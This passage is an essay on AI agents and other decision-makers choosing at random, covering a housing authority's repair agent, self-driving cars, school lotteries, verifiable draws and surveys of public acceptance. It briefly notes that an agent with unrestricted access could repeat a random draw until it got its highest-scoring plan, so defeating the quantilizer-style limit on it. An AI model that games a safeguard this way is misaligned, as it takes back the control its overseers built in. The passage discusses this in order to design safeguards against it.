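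Copies of an agent can accidentally share a single draw. If all 10,000 copies use the same seed and draw at the same point in the sequence, every family gets plan A on 5% of nights and none do on the rest. The average is still 500 a night, but 600 heaters would be far too few on the nights when anyone needed one.

### The tenant's view and the designer's view

A designer can see all 10,000 repairs, but each tenant sees only one. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose view an artificial agent should take. She calls this the moral proxy problem, because the agent decides on someone else's behalf. It could act for a "low-level agent", such as its user or the worker it replaces, or for a "high-level agent", such as a designer or regulator who can control many copies at once.

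The two may reasonably want different attitudes to risk. In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such cases at once, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so refusing to gamble seems unreasonable.

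Thoma makes the same point about a self-driving car. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Across 100,000 such cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

She concludes that an agent acting for its user should sometimes be risk averse, accepting a lower average to avoid a bad outcome, while an agent acting for a designer should be risk neutral and consider only the average. No agent can do both when they conflict, so someone has to choose. Acting for users respects reasonable disagreement about risk but may make overall results almost certainly worse. Acting for designers avoids those results but gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

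Neither view straightforwardly supports choosing randomly among repair plans. If the cautious tenant and the risk-neutral designer trust the scores, the averaging argument applies to both, and both would use plan A every time.

Doubt about the scores affects the two differently. Suppose exactly one of plans A, B and C has a hidden flaw, and each is equally likely to be the flawed one. Any single plan then has a one-in-three chance of leaving the tenant without a repair, and so does an even draw, so the draw does nothing for her. (It would help only if she couldn't assign any odds and wanted to limit the worst case.)

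If the designer uses plan B everywhere, there is a one-in-three chance that all 10,000 families go without repairs. With independent draws, about 3,300 families will almost certainly go without. The average is the same, but the authority may be able to help 3,300 families and not 10,000. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality doesn't apply here, because it assumes independent outcomes. If a plan is flawed, it is flawed in every building, so repeating the choice doesn't average the risk away. The designer therefore has a reason, which the individual tenant lacks, to spread families among the plans.

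But spreading them doesn't require chance. The designer could assign a third of the buildings to each plan and get the same overall result. A draw would then only determine which families get which plan, and the reason to use one would be fairness between them.

Tenants could also set their own level of caution. Some authors want self-driving cars to have ethical settings that users can adjust, and Thoma argues that if agents act for their users, attitudes to risk should be adjustable too. When a designer doesn't know a user's attitude, Thoma finds it attractive to assume the most cautious reasonable one. A tenant could choose a large q for her own boiler, which would keep the agent closer to the dispatchers' usual conduct. She shouldn't have the same freedom if a bad repair could flood the apartment below. Thoma cites a related worry from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that drivers might each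 choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer a world where everyone chose an altruistic one.

### When someone is almost certain to lose

Each family's risk on a given night is 5%, whether the authority runs one copy of the agent or 10,000. With 10,000 copies, though, the chance that no family gets plan A is less than one in 10^222, so the authority can no longer hope that nobody will be harmed.

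An ex ante contractualist would say, as in Frick's vaccine case, that this near-certainty doesn't in itself give any family a stronger complaint. Reibetanz won't discount an injury that someone is certain to suffer, so she would have to treat the 10,000 copies differently from the single one, even though no family's risk has changed.

Repetition can still weaken the ex ante case by making people's prospects unequal. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concerns routine risks, in contrast to Frick's large, one-off cases, and argues that these routine risks can't be divided into individual gambles with the same risk for everyone. The same is true of repairs. A family in a new building whose boiler fails once a winter has a 5% chance of getting plan A. A family in an old building whose boiler fails ten times has a 40% chance of getting it at least once. A policy that gives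 everyone equal odds in each draw can therefore put most of the risk on the tenants with the worst housing. To justify the policy ex ante, the authority has to compare families' prospects over the whole winter, and it may need to exclude plan A from buildings with frequent failures.

The authority should also look harder for the flaw when there are more draws. Finding and removing it would prevent 5 points of expected harm for one family on one night, and 1.5 million points for 10,000 copies over 30 nights. An authority running that many copies would have to search much harder than it would for a single boiler before it could tell a cold family that it tried to find out what was wrong with plan A and couldn't.

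## Who answers for a random choice, and can it be checked?

A family that gets plan A by bad luck may want to know who is responsible. One possible answer is nobody, because the draw was random. The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum has defended a similar view for self-driving cars. In *Randomness*, an interview on the website of the French telecom company Orange, he proposes that a car facing an unavoidable accident should choose at random whom to protect and whom to sacrifice.

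### Taking the machine out of ethics

Grinbaum first considers two other proposals. The public could vote on who should die, or engineers could give the car a function that assigns a number to each outcome. He thinks neither would be ethically flawless. A function fixed in advance can't take account of consequences that are still uncertain, and a conflict between values can't be reduced to a comparison like 7 > 4. When Grinbaum has to weigh justice against freedom, he relies on context and instinct and can't fully explain the result. A random choice restores some of this opacity, which a calculation lacks.

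In his view, technology will always do some harm, so the aim is to keep good and bad as purely human concepts rather than to stop cars from ever killing anyone. A car that calculated who should die would be acting as a moral agent, while one that drew lots would stay outside "the field of ethical judgement".

In a discussion with Grinbaum, Frédéric Serval, a data analysis manager at LEGO, objects that computers produce only pseudo-random numbers. Grinbaum replies that apparent randomness is enough, as long as users think the choice is random. He gives the example of programs with undefined behavior, where the programmer doesn't know what some instructions will do. He cares most about trust in the procedure, which he illustrates with the biblical story of Joshua, who draws lots to find out who stole forbidden goods. The lot falls on Achan, who protests that it could have fallen on Joshua.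 Joshua answers that lots will also divide the promised land among the tribes, and Achan confesses so that people will keep trusting lots.

The story gives the proposal little support. God had ordered the draw, and it had a correct result because Achan was guilty. A car's draw has no correct result, because none of the pedestrians did anything wrong. Apparent randomness is also a weak standard. A program with undefined behavior may do the same thing every time on a given computer, so a whole fleet might always swerve left. Pedestrians on the left would then bear all the risk while the public believed that chance was deciding.

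### Who chose the odds?

In any such proposal, someone has to decide to use a lottery, as the social theorist Jon Elster explains in *Taming Chance* (1987). Someone must also match the possible results to the options, for example by assigning heads to Ana and tails to Ben. A second lottery could do the matching, but its results would need matching too, so at some stage a person has to do it.

The way engineers list a system's options can change each person's risk, even when every option is equally likely. Suppose a car can brake and hit one pedestrian, swerve left and hit a second, or swerve right and hit a third. An even draw gives each a one-in-three risk. If the engineers list a gentle left swerve and a sharp left swerve separately, an even draw among the four maneuvers gives the second pedestrian a one-in-two risk and the others one in four. The engineers should have noticed that their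 list made her twice as likely to be hit as either of the others, even though nobody decided that her life was worth less.

Grinbaum may be right that a car drawing lots makes no moral judgment, but the people who set up the draw still make several, including whether even odds are right when two people are on one side and one is on the other.

Public lotteries often give people unequal odds, and someone had to approve the reasons. Elster describes Georgia's land lottery of 1832, which gave most citizens one chance but gave orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families two. New York City uses random numbers to break ties between children who apply to the same school. According to New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions*, twins who apply together both get the better of their two numbers. A child applying alone has about a 6% chance of a number in the best sixteenth,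 and twins have about 12%. Helping twins attend the same school is a sensible aim, but the rule gives them an advantage over other children, and city officials are responsible for that choice.

Responsibility for the housing agent divides in a similar way. The staff are responsible for leaving plan A on the list. Whoever set q at 0.2 is responsible for the agent using plan A on 5% of nights, whereas the dispatchers used it on 1%. The manager who approved 10,000 copies is responsible for the scale. If a supplier chose these settings and didn't tell the authority, the supplier shares the blame, though the authority should have asked. Nobody chose which families would get plan A, but the manager could have worked out roughly how many would get it each night.

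### Planning around a draw

Critics also object that nobody can predict what a random agent will do. Nobody can predict a single action, but the authority can publish the odds, which are enough for some people. A regulator can compare them with the agent's record. If plan A has published odds of 5% and the agent picks it 600 times in 10,000 repairs, the agent almost certainly isn't following those odds. A planner can use the published 5% to decide how many portable heaters to buy. Both are better off than they would be with a deterministic agent whose rule nobody had disclosed.

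The odds are much less useful to someone whose plans depend on one decision. If Ana knows only that she has a 50% chance of heat tonight, she can't tell whether to take her children to her sister's apartment. The authority can help by making the draw early enough that she learns the result before she has to act and doesn't need to predict it.

Parents in New York campaigned for this kind of notice. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist who worked with them, describes the campaign in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*. Officials at first refused to release children's lottery numbers, partly because they said families couldn't understand such long strings of digits and letters. Parents then requested the numbers under the state's freedom of information law, and since 2022 the city has shown them to middle- and high-school applicants before applications are due.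 Students could list only 12 schools, and in 2021 about 7% of high-school applicants got none of their choices. A family that knows its number is bad can spend its time visiting schools where the child has a realistic chance of getting in.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) shows that early notice can leave people worse off overall when they compete. To simplify the argument, suppose two schools, Oak and Elm, have one seat each, and two families can each apply to only one school. The Lees value Oak at 51 and Elm at 49, while the Parks value Oak at 90 and Elm at 10. If neither family knows its lottery number, the Lees should apply to Elm, because a safe 49 is better than half a chance of 51. The Parks then get Oak, and the total value is 139. If both families know their numbers before applying, the one with the better number takes Oak. If that is the Lees,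 they gain 2 points and the Parks lose 80. The total averages only 100 across the two possible orders.

In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026), groups of three people competed for places at two imaginary schools. School A had only one place, which paid 30 Australian dollars. A place at school B paid either 40 or 10, and people could pay to find out which before choosing. In theory, telling people only roughly where they stood in line should have produced the best results overall, but telling them exactly did better because they made fewer mistakes when the situation was easier to understand.

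These results favor early disclosure, though officials should watch for the crowding that Naghizadeh and Wang describe. The housing authority doesn't have this problem, because Ben is no worse off when Ana learns that she lost. With inspections, however, contractors shouldn't learn the result of a draw until the inspector arrives. They can still know that each has an even chance of an inspection every week, and the authority can publish every past draw.

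### What a full explanation would contain

A cold family learns very little from hearing that "the computer picked plan C at random," even though it is true. To explain the choice fully, the authority would first say why it didn't simply use plan A, which had the highest score, and who decided that plan C was acceptable. It would then explain that the odds of 5%, 45% and 50% come from the dispatchers' records and from the decision to set q at 0.2. Finally, it would report the draw, for example that the number was 0.73 and that anything from 0.50 up meant plan C. The authority should also say plainly that there is no further reason why C came up instead of B.

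It should also say how much chance mattered. San Francisco's school assignment system uses chance only to break ties between students with the same priority. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed parents there for *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, and none felt they clearly understood the system. Parents call it "the lottery", and many believe it is mostly or entirely random. A parent who believes that has no reason to ask about the priority rules, which may have mattered far more than chance.

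European law gives people a right to some of this explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

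That suggestion doesn't work well for lotteries. If Ana and Ben have equal claims and Ana loses a coin toss, nothing about her explains the result. In a weighted lottery, different data might have changed only the odds. In the earlier example, a household with a claim of 9 had a 31% chance, and a claim of 10 would have raised that chance to 33%. The court's broader requirement should cover the odds and the fact that there was a draw, but the case before the court didn't involve a lottery.

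The GDPR right is also narrower than the family's question. It concerns the use of personal data, and the draw among four ways to fix a boiler may not have used any, so the authority might have no duty under this rule to explain why plan A was on the list. The decision also may not count as fully automated if a dispatcher genuinely reviews each draw before sending the crew.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets essential public benefits or admission to a school. The right was due to apply from August 2026, although EU lawmakers have since revisited the timetable for high-risk systems. Article 86 doesn't mention odds or rejected options. A simple random-number program probably isn't an AI system under the Act, so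 moving the draw out of the agent could weaken the family's right to an explanation of it, even though the move is otherwise good practice. The authority should give the full explanation whether or not the law requires one.

### Judges who toss coins

Courts give reasons for their decisions, and judges who have used chance instead have been disciplined. In 1982 a Manhattan judge, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a pickpocket would spend 20 or 30 days in jail. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct later decided to remove him from office. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed Judge James Michael Shull, who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. Both men faced other complaints, so neither case shows that a judge would be removed for a coin toss alone.

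Still, the tosses were wrong for the same reason that random verdicts would be, because they replaced the evidence and left a higher court no reasoning to review. Elster, whose lectures grew partly out of a colleague's suggestion that coin tosses might resolve custody disputes, notes that a divorcing couple could agree to settle custody that way. The parents would be giving up their own claim to a reasoned decision, which a judge can't give up for them.

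Virginia law settles tied elections by lot. In January 2018, officials drew a name from a bowl to fill a seat in the state's House of Delegates, and the result kept Republicans in control of the chamber. Legislators had approved this method beforehand, and the tied vote gave officials no reason to prefer either candidate. Shull, by contrast, had a duty to weigh the evidence before him.

The same distinction applies to the housing authority. A manager can approve a lottery in advance for households with equal claims. A dispatcher who lets the agent choose randomly between two plans because comparing them would be tedious is acting more like Shull.

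### How to check a draw

Even a good explanation won't help much if Ana suspects that someone rigged the draw. The simplest safeguard is a log of the seed, the program, the list of names and their order. Anyone with the log can run the program again and confirm that it picks Ben. This would expose a clerk who changed the result afterward, but not one who tried different seeds in private until Ben won, which takes only two attempts on average. Even a random-looking seed could have been chosen this way. In Elster's example, a school gives prizes to ten of twenty pupils by matching an alphabetical list of their names to a patternless sequence of ones and zeros. If someone chose the sequence, the pupils could still suspect favoritism.

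The authority can prevent this by committing itself before the draw. It picks a secret number and publishes a hash of it, which is a kind of digital fingerprint. A hash is easy to calculate from the number, but nobody can realistically work backward from it or find a second number with the same hash. The authority then combines its secret with a number from a public randomness service, also called a beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes a new random value every minute. For Ana and Ben, the steps could be:

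1. At 6:00, the authority publishes a code for each request and a rule. A final number from 0 to 49 sends the crew to the first request, and 50 to 99 sends it to the second.
2. It also publishes the hash of its secret number, 37, and says it will use the beacon's 6:05 value.
3. At 6:05, the beacon's value gives the number 85.
4. The authority reveals 37. Anyone can check the hash, add 37 and 85 to get 122, and keep the last two digits. The result is 22, so the crew goes to the first request.

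The authority couldn't have chosen 37 to favor anyone, because it didn't know that 85 was coming. The beacon's operators couldn't have chosen 85 to favor anyone, because they didn't know about 37. (A real system needs a secret with dozens of digits. With only a hundred possibilities, anyone could hash them all and find 37.)

The remaining weakness is that at 6:05 the authority knows the result before anybody else. If it wanted Ben to win and Ana had won, it could claim to have lost the secret and hold another draw, which would raise Ben's chance from 50% to 75%. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, call this the last-revealer problem. In their prototype, every participant contributes a secret, and if someone refuses to reveal theirs, the program uses that person's published hash instead. The program also adds a public-ledger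 value that doesn't exist until the deadline for revealing secrets has passed. Withholding a secret still changes the result, but nobody can tell in advance whom the change will help.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 10,000 test lotteries with five participants each, and the wins were spread evenly. The even spread shows that the calculation isn't biased, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could cheat. They accept that whoever assembles the last entry in the ledger might still have some influence. To allocate one repair visit, the authority could drop its own secret and rely on the beacon alone. It would then have nothing to withhold, and the beacon's operators are unlikely to care who gets the visit.

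An authority that makes thousands of draws a night may prefer a verifiable random function. It uses a secret key to turn each request into a random number and a proof. Anyone can check the proof with the matching public key, and each request has only one valid number. The authority must still decide in advance how to label requests, or a clerk could relabel Ben's request until it got a good number.

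None of these methods checks the list of names. Elster describes a court case about jury selection in Atlantic City, where the list had about 180,000 names for about 130,000 eligible people. Almost 40% of those people had twice the chance of selection as the rest, and a perfectly random draw from the list would not have changed that.

### One draw each

All of these protections fail if people can draw again. In 2022 a mother in Manhattan discovered that New York students could cancel their school application, start over and get a new lottery number. Ten attempts would have given a student about a 48% chance of getting at least one number in the best sixteenth of the range. The city found 163 students with new numbers, out of about 129,000 applicants, and restored their original numbers, according to a newspaper report quoted in the economist Alvin Roth's blog post *NYC plugs a school choice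 leak (of random numbers)* (2022).

Marian suggests that the likely cause was software that gave lottery numbers to applications instead of students, which did no harm until families could see the numbers (letter in Roth, *More on NYC school choice lotteries*, 2022). For its youngest applicants, the city now hides the numbers until applications close. The enrollment office says this stops parents from creating several accounts to compare numbers (Szarf, *Alert! Update in Application Process for 3-K Prek and K*, 2025).

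Officials can also reuse an old draw when they should make a new one. The city had said that every applicant would get a new number for each waitlist. Parents compared their positions and grew suspicious, and in July 2022 the city confirmed that it had reused the original numbers at some schools. Students with bad numbers were put at a disadvantage a second time, and some had used places on their school lists in the hope of getting a better number.

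New York City shows families their random numbers and has published the code that generates them, a standard function that receives no information about the child. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) is out of date in saying that the city doesn't disclose its process to parents or students. It reports that officials defend the secrecy by citing trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system. The paper's wider argument still applies. People can game a system only by changing something about themselves without too much effort or expense, and nobody can change a random number unless the software lets them draw another.

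The published code doesn't prove that a particular draw was honest. Parents can't confirm that the city ran this code, and the function leaves no seed they could use to repeat the draw. Once a family has seen its number, the city can't change it without the family noticing, but the family can't check anyone else's number. The city's page doesn't describe any outside check.

The housing authority should therefore allow one draw per household per night, even if a household files several requests. It should log every draw, including any that fail, and decide beforehand what happens if the crew can't reach the winner. If the staff learn new facts after the draw, such as that there is a baby in Ben's apartment, they should change the decision openly and give the reason, because drawing again would hide that reason.

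### Can a language model toss a fair coin?

Several tests suggest that an authority wouldn't get a fair coin toss just by asking its language-model agent for one. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that models asked for random numbers often gave nearly the same answer every time, and that the answer depended on the model and the language of the request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to toss a coin in 200 separate requests, and it answered heads 85% of the time. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of requests.

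In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with reasoning switched off, asking each for a coin toss 50 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English but 54% in Chinese, while Qwen 3.6 Plus answered heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English but usually answered heads in French. In 50 tosses, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 36–64 about 6% of the time, so Kimi K2.5's 36% heads in English could be luck. The more extreme results are less likely to be.

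A model can describe the right odds without choosing according to them. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because some of their tests would have needed a temperature of about 17 to produce the right odds, and OpenAI's maximum was 2. Models trained to follow instructions did worse on average than the versions without that training.

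In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal odds. An attacker who knows the odds should succeed 75% of the time against an even draw. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server in 70% of requests and another in only 0.1%, so an attacker who knew this could target the second server and succeed 99.9% of the time. They also found that the order of the options in the request could change which one a model favored.

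If the housing agent always assigned heads to the first name in alphabetical order and answered heads 84% of the time, Ana would beat Ben in 84 of 100 ties. The mathematician John von Neumann's trick for biased coins might help. The agent tosses twice and picks Ana for heads then tails or Ben for tails then heads. If the two results match, it starts over. Each mixed result has a probability of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13%, so Ana and Ben have equal chances. But the trick works only if the bias stays constant and the tosses are independent, and it never finishes if the model always answers tails.

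Models are better at choosing with the right odds when the randomness comes from outside. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models could turn a random number in the request into a choice with the right odds, but could fail when the conversion was complicated. If a separate program makes the draw, it should keep its own log and refuse a second draw for the same request, because an agent with unrestricted access could repeat the draw until it got the plan with the highest score.

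## Do people accept decisions made by chance?

Ana could check every step of the authority's draw and still think it shouldn't have decided by chance. In surveys and experiments, many people object to deciding by chance even when they can't say which option is better. The share who object varies widely with the stakes and the wording of the question.

### Equal reasons, but no coin

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a car crash has critically injured a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man, and the hospital has only one free place in intensive care. The man caused the crash, but he probably has more years to live. One group of 61 students judged the arguments for saving each victim, and 59% found them equally strong. Another group of 58 had to say what the doctors should do, and only 17% chose a coin toss.

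The gap was about the same when another 90 students were asked about fairness. Of those who judged the arguments, 76% called them equally fair, but only 36% of those who had to decide called the coin toss the fairest choice.

Some participants may have hoped that the doctors could still find a deciding reason. Keren and Teigen tested this with 314 students. In the ordinary version of the story, 23% of those who had to decide chose the coin. The share rose to 48% when Keren and Teigen stressed that both doctors were firmly set on their own views, and to 40% when a third doctor in the story asked whether anyone had a better idea than a coin.

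Wording made an even bigger difference. When the third option was to "toss a coin", 30% chose it, compared with 67% when it was to "use a random device" and 78% when it was to give both victims "an equal chance". A coin toss fits all three descriptions. People did not think the coin was a bad random device, since it came first when another group had to pick the fairest of four supposedly random methods. Keren and Teigen conclude that people approve of random choice in principle but dislike seeing anyone put it into practice.

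### Higher stakes, fewer coins

People accept a coin toss more readily when little depends on it. Keren and Teigen described two friends choosing between a play and a jazz concert, and 52% of participants favored a coin toss. Only 30% favored one for deciding whose name should come first on a journal article, and 26% for deciding which of two patients should get a kidney.

People were no more likely to choose a coin when losing didn't mean certain death. In one version of the crash story, the hospital had a modern unit that offered an 80% chance of survival and an old one that offered 40%. In that version, 29% chose a coin, compared with 31% when the patient who lost would certainly die.

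People can also resist the use of chance in public decisions. Keren and Teigen cite a 1997 study by Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, who asked a large representative sample in Switzerland how the country should choose sites for nuclear waste. Only 26% rated a lottery acceptable. More accepted negotiation, and more accepted leaving the decision to foreign experts.

### When the options are equal

People don't always notice when nothing separates the candidates, which is when a lottery should be easiest to accept. Keren and Teigen replaced the crash victims with two middle-aged women and left out who caused the accident. Participants who saw only this version rated the coin toss 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability, about the same as the 3.3 that others gave it for the original pair. Those who had already rated the original pair gave it 5.5 for the two women. They seem to have realized, by comparing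 the cases, that the second offered no reason to prefer either person.

This may explain why McElfresh and colleagues found more support for coin flips between nearly identical kidney patients. Their participants judged a series of pairs, so they could see how little the patients in some pairs differed.

Researchers who apply for grants also care whether the candidates are equal. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for risky but potentially transformative health research. A panel rejects proposals that don't meet its criteria, then a spreadsheet randomly draws winners from the rest. Of the 126 people who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% didn't. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favor of a lottery and 37% against.

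Several supporters said that a lottery was acceptable because the remaining proposals were of equal merit. Ten people suggested that other grant programs fund the outstanding proposals first and draw lots among the rest. Jain and colleagues recommend this approach, called a partial lottery. Funders may need it only occasionally. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, panels used random selection for 8 of 134 fellowship applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. Some panel members had reservations at first, but acceptance grew.

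### Does it matter who draws?

People find a coin toss more attractive when they distrust whoever would otherwise choose. Keren and Teigen asked 81 people to rate a doctor's options for allocating a kidney. The coin toss averaged 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient and 5.5 when one was the doctor's distant relative.

People may also prefer that somebody else toss the coin. In a 1994 experiment by Beattie and colleagues, which Keren and Teigen describe, participants imagined dividing an estate between two sisters who both wanted an antique piano. 63% wanted another person to toss a coin for it, and 29% wanted to decide themselves.

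A machine could be that other party. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans what a self-driving car should do if it must kill either one pedestrian or two. About 68% said that it should kill the one, but 31% wanted it to choose between the two outcomes at random, with equal odds. Choosing at random would kill 1.5 people on average, so these participants accepted an average of 0.5 more deaths to avoid choosing the victim directly.

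Support for random choice was higher when neither option was clearly better. Another 372 Americans considered a hospital algorithm that could send the only available specialist to a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of these participants, 51% wanted the algorithm to choose between the patients at random.

Bodenschatz and colleagues also tested decisions with real money. German students earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. Fifty of them then had to cancel one person's earnings, cancel two people's, or let a computer pick between those outcomes at random. Of these, 46% chose the random draw, compared with 35% of 52 students whose decisions had no effect on anyone's pay. With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

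The students might have used the draw to avoid responsibility. To check, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to rate how moral each of the three choices was. Half gave their highest rating to the person who let the computer draw, and 46% gave it to the person who canceled one payment. Many people therefore consider the draw a moral choice, although the ratings can't show why the original students chose it.

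| Decision | Who draws | Share choosing chance | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play or concert | Person | 52% | Keren and Teigen |
| First author of an article | Person | 30% | Keren and Teigen |
| Which patient gets a kidney | Person | 26% | Keren and Teigen |
| Which patient gets a specialist | Machine | 51% | Bodenschatz and colleagues |
| Kill one pedestrian or two | Machine | 31% | Bodenschatz and colleagues |
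| Cancel one person's pay or two people's | Machine | 46% | Bodenschatz and colleagues |

The apparent preference for a machine's draw across the two hospital cases may have other causes. Bodenschatz and colleagues adapted their case from Keren and Teigen's and kept the patients almost the same, but they offered a "random draw" instead of a coin toss. That kind of change more than doubled support in Keren and Teigen's own experiment. The studies were also done about a decade apart, with participants from different countries. To isolate the effect of the machine, researchers would have to describe the same draw to everyone and vary only who makes it.

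### When people can ask for an expert

People favor machine draws much less when they can ask for a human decision instead. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) told 358 American adults about two AI models that were equally good overall but gave different results for some people. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumors, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. They then compared ways to resolve these differences, two at a time, and picked the one they thought was better.

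Participants picked a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that offered one, but picked a random choice in only 27.9% of the pairs that offered it. The only option about as unpopular was giving everyone in dispute the bad outcome. Participants even preferred keeping the first model and ignoring the second over choosing at random. Meyer and colleagues point out that, for someone who meets the system only once, an arbitrary model differs little in practice from a random draw. They suggest that people may value a fixed model's predictability and accountability.

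Random choice was about 11 percentage points more popular when the system gave a benefit than when it imposed a penalty. It also seemed more popular when the stakes were low, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Before they saw any list of options, participants often suggested chance for the airline upgrades, while more than 80% of those asked about tumors mentioned a human expert.

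These results pose a difficulty for Jain and colleagues' proposal to draw lots where models disagree. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people expect machine learning to find a best answer, so they see flipping a coin as giving up. They didn't test whether people would change their minds after learning that no better answer was available.

*Randomized Classifiers vs Human Decision-Makers* (Erdélyi, Erdélyi and Estivill-Castro, 2021) is more optimistic and concludes that society seems to accept AI that acts randomly. Its survey covered 53 Australian teachers at technology workshops, 124 American graduates online, 17 visitors to a university open day and 13 computing academics. The survey questions give the conclusion little support. One describes a self-driving car that chooses at random which of two pedestrians to hit, then asks whether a human driver could make an equally good or better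 random choice. Someone who thought the car should never choose at random could still answer that computers are better at choosing randomly.

The least popular answers to that question were a human acting alone and a fully automatic program. When the question was about which of several equally deserving passengers should leave a plane, respondents' answers shifted toward the computer. Erdélyi and colleagues call this shift statistically significant for the teachers, academics and visitors, but the p-values for the academics and visitors were 0.09 and 0.12, above the survey's threshold of 0.05.

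Most people agreed with a statement that computers could generate random numbers "to make fair decisions" between people of equal merit. This statement came closest to asking about acceptance, but people may have been endorsing the random numbers more than the decisions.

### After the draw

A lottery has to be acceptable to the people who lose it, but there is much less evidence about them. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 78% of past winners accepted the lottery, compared with 44% of those whose proposals the panel had declined. The panel had rejected the second group before the draw, so these figures don't compare its winners with its losers. Only five people who had lost the draw replied. Three of them accepted it for Explorer Grants, and none wanted it for other grants.

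Bodenschatz and colleagues mention press reports from Pennsylvania, where hospitals used a lottery to allocate remdesivir, a Covid-19 drug. Patients who didn't get the drug reportedly still supported the lottery, which is encouraging but anecdotal.

People can also support a lottery without thinking it especially fair. In 2024, a German foundation that funds university teaching received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 by lot and invited only those applicants to submit full proposals for review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) found that 49.6% of the applicants who answered preferred this system and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. The lottery was favored by 84% on workload but only 35% on fairness. Many of its supporters apparently valued the time it saved them.

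When a lottery is repeated, most people want the prizes spread among the entrants. Huesch and Brady (2010), in *Allowing repeat winners*, asked 261 people, mostly students, about two consecutive raffles, each with ten entrants and a $50 prize. Respondents chose whether the winner of the first raffle could enter the second. When they imagined being entrants, 78% chose to exclude the winner, as did 75% when they imagined watching.

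Everyone's expected winnings are $10 under either rule, and excluding the winner raises each person's chance of winning something only from 19% to 20%, so people have little selfish reason to prefer one rule. When asked as entrants, 25 people said they wanted the exclusion because it was fairer. When asked as onlookers, 71 did. The prizes were imaginary, but the result supports alternating repair visits between Ana and Ben instead of tossing a new coin every night.

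Huesch and Brady ask whether someone who has already lost one lottery should be exempt from the next. A family that has already had plan A is in that position. Huesch and Brady didn't test lotteries that assign burdens.

### Draws between plans

Nearly all these studies are about who gets something scarce or who suffers a harm, so we can learn little from them about whether tenants would let an agent pick at random from four ways of fixing their boiler.

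The nearest case is an experiment that Keren and Teigen mention but hadn't published, in which a doctor who can't decide between two treatments for one cancer patient tosses a coin. No other patient is competing for treatment, so fairness between people is no reason for or against the toss. They report that participants still strongly disliked it, but give no figures.

People are more willing to use chance in their own lives. About half of participants accepted a coin toss between the play and the concert, which were two plans for the same pair of friends. *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny* (2020) describes an online study by Levitt in which people who were undecided about a change in their lives saw a virtual coin toss. Two and six months later, those whose toss favored the change were more likely to have made it. But they had chosen to consult a coin about their own decision, whereas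 a tenant whose agent draws plan C has chosen neither the draw nor the plans.

None of these studies explained to participants the safety argument for a quantilizer. Tenants might accept that argument, or they might ask for an engineer, as Meyer and colleagues' participants probably would. The authority could find out by describing the boiler case to two groups of tenants and including an engineer's review among the options for only one group.

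### What acceptance can show

Bodenschatz and colleagues argue that a democracy should let machines choose at random only if this fits voters' moral intuitions. Acceptance matters for trust and legitimacy. Tenants who feel insulted by a coin toss may stop reporting faults or refuse to cooperate with the crew, even if the odds were fair.

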